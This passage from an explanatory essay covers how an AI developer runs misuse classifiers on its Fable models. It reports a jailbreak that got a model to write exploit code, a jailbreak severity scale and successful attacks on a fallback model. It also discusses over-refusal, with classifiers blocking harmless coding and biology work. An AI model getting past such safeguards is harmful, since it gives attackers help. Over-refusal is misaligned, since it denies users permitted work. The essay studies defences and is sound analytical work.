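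Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered Fable 5's classifiers. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of queries that the system on Sonnet 4.5 refused, because a session can include many queries. If each query had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions with 20 queries would include at least one trigger. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much stricter Anthropic had become.

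Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls already described, because researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so by its account the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic still retrained the classifier. The new version blocked the researchers' technique but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

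Anthropic then drafted a scale for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. It scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to the tools that attackers already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to use?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which staff can raise but not lower. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic promises to start adding temporary protections against the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Retraining a classifier in a hurry can cause extra false alarms, and a scale like this could save an operator from doing so whenever someone announces a bypass.

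Anthropic also published the rules behind the cybersecurity classifiers, which sort requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, attacks on power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
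| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Publishing the rules lets users tell whether the classifier made a mistake or applied the policy as intended. Under the policy, penetration testing requests go to the weaker model, so retraining the classifier won't help penetration testers until the policy changes. Malware analysis is allowed, so an analyst whose request goes to the weaker model can report a false positive.

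### When the correct label changes

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed its biology rules, a rare public example of a developer causing concept drift on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked it.

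In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The change mostly helped healthcare workers and people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

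The 85% figure measures how much less the classifier interferes with users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. A developer could cut interference by the same amount by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests. To show that better rules made the difference, Anthropic would have to publish the classifier's recall before and after the change, measured on requests that both sets of rules forbid.

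Changing the rules also makes some labels in old test sets wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 saved biology requests that the old rules blocked, and the new rules allow 850 of them. A new classifier that follows the new rules perfectly will flag only 150. Its recall against the old labels is 15%, so an automatic check that compares each new version with the last would reject it. The developer has to relabel the test set before retraining starts, or at least remove the requests whose labels have changed.

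Labels can also change even when the rules don't. Anthropic's cybersecurity policy forbids Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can't find, but treats finding easier flaws as low-risk. If another company releases a better model, some forbidden requests become low-risk. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks also depends on what other tools can do. The company's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

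A classifier trained on last year's examples doesn't account for improvements in other models, so it keeps blocking requests that are now low-risk under its policy. The developer can correct this only by rechecking the labels when strong new models appear elsewhere. A retraining schedule based on changes in the developer's own traffic would miss this problem because users may be asking the same things as before.

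### Rules in the training data or in the prompt

Anthropic took weeks to rewrite the rules, regenerate the data and retrain. A quicker method is to give a general language model the rules in its prompt, along with the text to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. Once a developer edits the policy document, the model applies the new rules to the next message.

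This flexibility requires extra computation for every message. If the policy is 6,000 tokens long and the average message is 300, the classifier reads an average of 6,300 tokens per message, 21 times as many as a classifier that learned the policy in training. The developer can avoid most of this extra computation by storing the model's processing of the policy and reusing it for every message. This doesn't reduce the computation for the tokens that a reasoning model writes before its verdict, because those are different each time.

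Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted in three ways: with instructions alone, with a request to reason first, and with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked the most jailbreaks, added the fewest refusals and needed the least computation. They needed less computation partly because they were built on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. But training allows a small model to do the job, so the comparison is fair for a developer choosing between the two.

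The test doesn't cover the case in which prompting has the advantage, because the rules never changed during it. A trained classifier is more accurate than a prompted model under the rules it learned, but for a few weeks after a change it still applies the old ones. Whether the prompted model does better over those weeks depends on how many requests the change affects. If a company forbids one rare kind of request, the old classifier is still right about nearly everything else, but if the company allows most biology requests again, the classifier is wrong about most of the biology requests it sees.

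The two methods work well together. After a change, a model given the new policy can check only the requests in the affected area, while the trained classifier handles the rest. The same model can relabel saved traffic and test sets under the new rules, which speeds up retraining. The policy has to be detailed, because Berlin and Swanda found that models labeling from a short definition often disagree. A classifier trained on those labels would be just as inconsistent.

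### False alarms and verified users

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference between their scores shows how the safeguards affect performance. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own figures for version 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on unrelated tasks. Other developers could make the same comparison before each update, running the test with classifiers on and off, to catch a rise in false alarms before their customers do.

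The weaker model that answers flagged requests can also be vulnerable to attack. According to paddo, all the successful attacks in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 were against that model. This is better than a successful attack on Fable itself because the attacker gets less capable help. But developers upgrade the weaker model too, as Anthropic did when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Each upgrade gives better answers to users whose harmless requests are flagged, but it also gives more capable help to attackers who succeed against the weaker model.

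Anthropic has acknowledged that many users find Fable's safeguards too broad. Its main response for professionals is to verify them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programs. Everyone else gets Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields.

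Verification also changes the traffic that Fable's classifiers receive. Suppose they flag 10,000 security requests a day, 9,900 from professionals and 100 from attackers, so that 1% of the flags are correct. If nine tenths of the professionals move to Mythos, 1,090 flagged requests remain and precision rises to about 9% with no change to the classifier, which makes the flags more useful to reviewers. The professionals who remain, such as students and people who work alone and can't easily prove what they do, get the same false alarms as before, but fewer people are left to complain about them.

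Mythos use also needs monitoring, because someone could steal a verified account. An operator could send unusual activity to human reviewers, who might notice that someone has suddenly started using a hospital's account to ask about power stations.

### The November pause and duties after release

On 30 November 2026, three weeks after Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its leader, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) describes the aim as better testing and security, so that people can't easily misuse the models.

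Anthropic has separately delayed training its next model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that the company had already kept Mythos from release for four months.

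The pause reverses the order that Anthropic followed with Fable 5, because the work on safeguards now comes before release. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 behind a very broad classifier and narrowed the classifier while people used the model. In August it defended this by saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Users should meet fewer false alarms at launch if the work succeeds, and attackers have no new public model to practise on in the meantime. But the developers also get no traffic from the new model to learn from, and OpenAI found in 2022 that labelled live traffic can improve a classifier far more than synthetic examples do.

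Developers can partly make up for this by running new classifiers silently on the traffic of current models, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. That would reveal most false alarms on ordinary requests, but not what people will ask once a model can do things no earlier model could. Developers will therefore still need to check the thresholds in the first weeks after a launch.

Governments have begun to take an interest in the period after launch. When the US lifted its export controls in June, Anthropic promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already tested Fable 5's classifiers before and after the retraining. In Europe, developers of the most capable models who sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code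 of Practice (2025) agree to keep monitoring those models after release and to report serious incidents.

Independent tests are most useful if officials repeat them. A July test of a new safeguard shows how it handled the attacks testers knew at the time, and Anthropic changed its biology classifier substantially in August. An agency that kept a private set of attacks and harmless requests, and reran it after every major update, could tell whether a developer had reduced false alarms by missing more attacks. The agency would have to relabel the set whenever the rules changed, just as the developer does.
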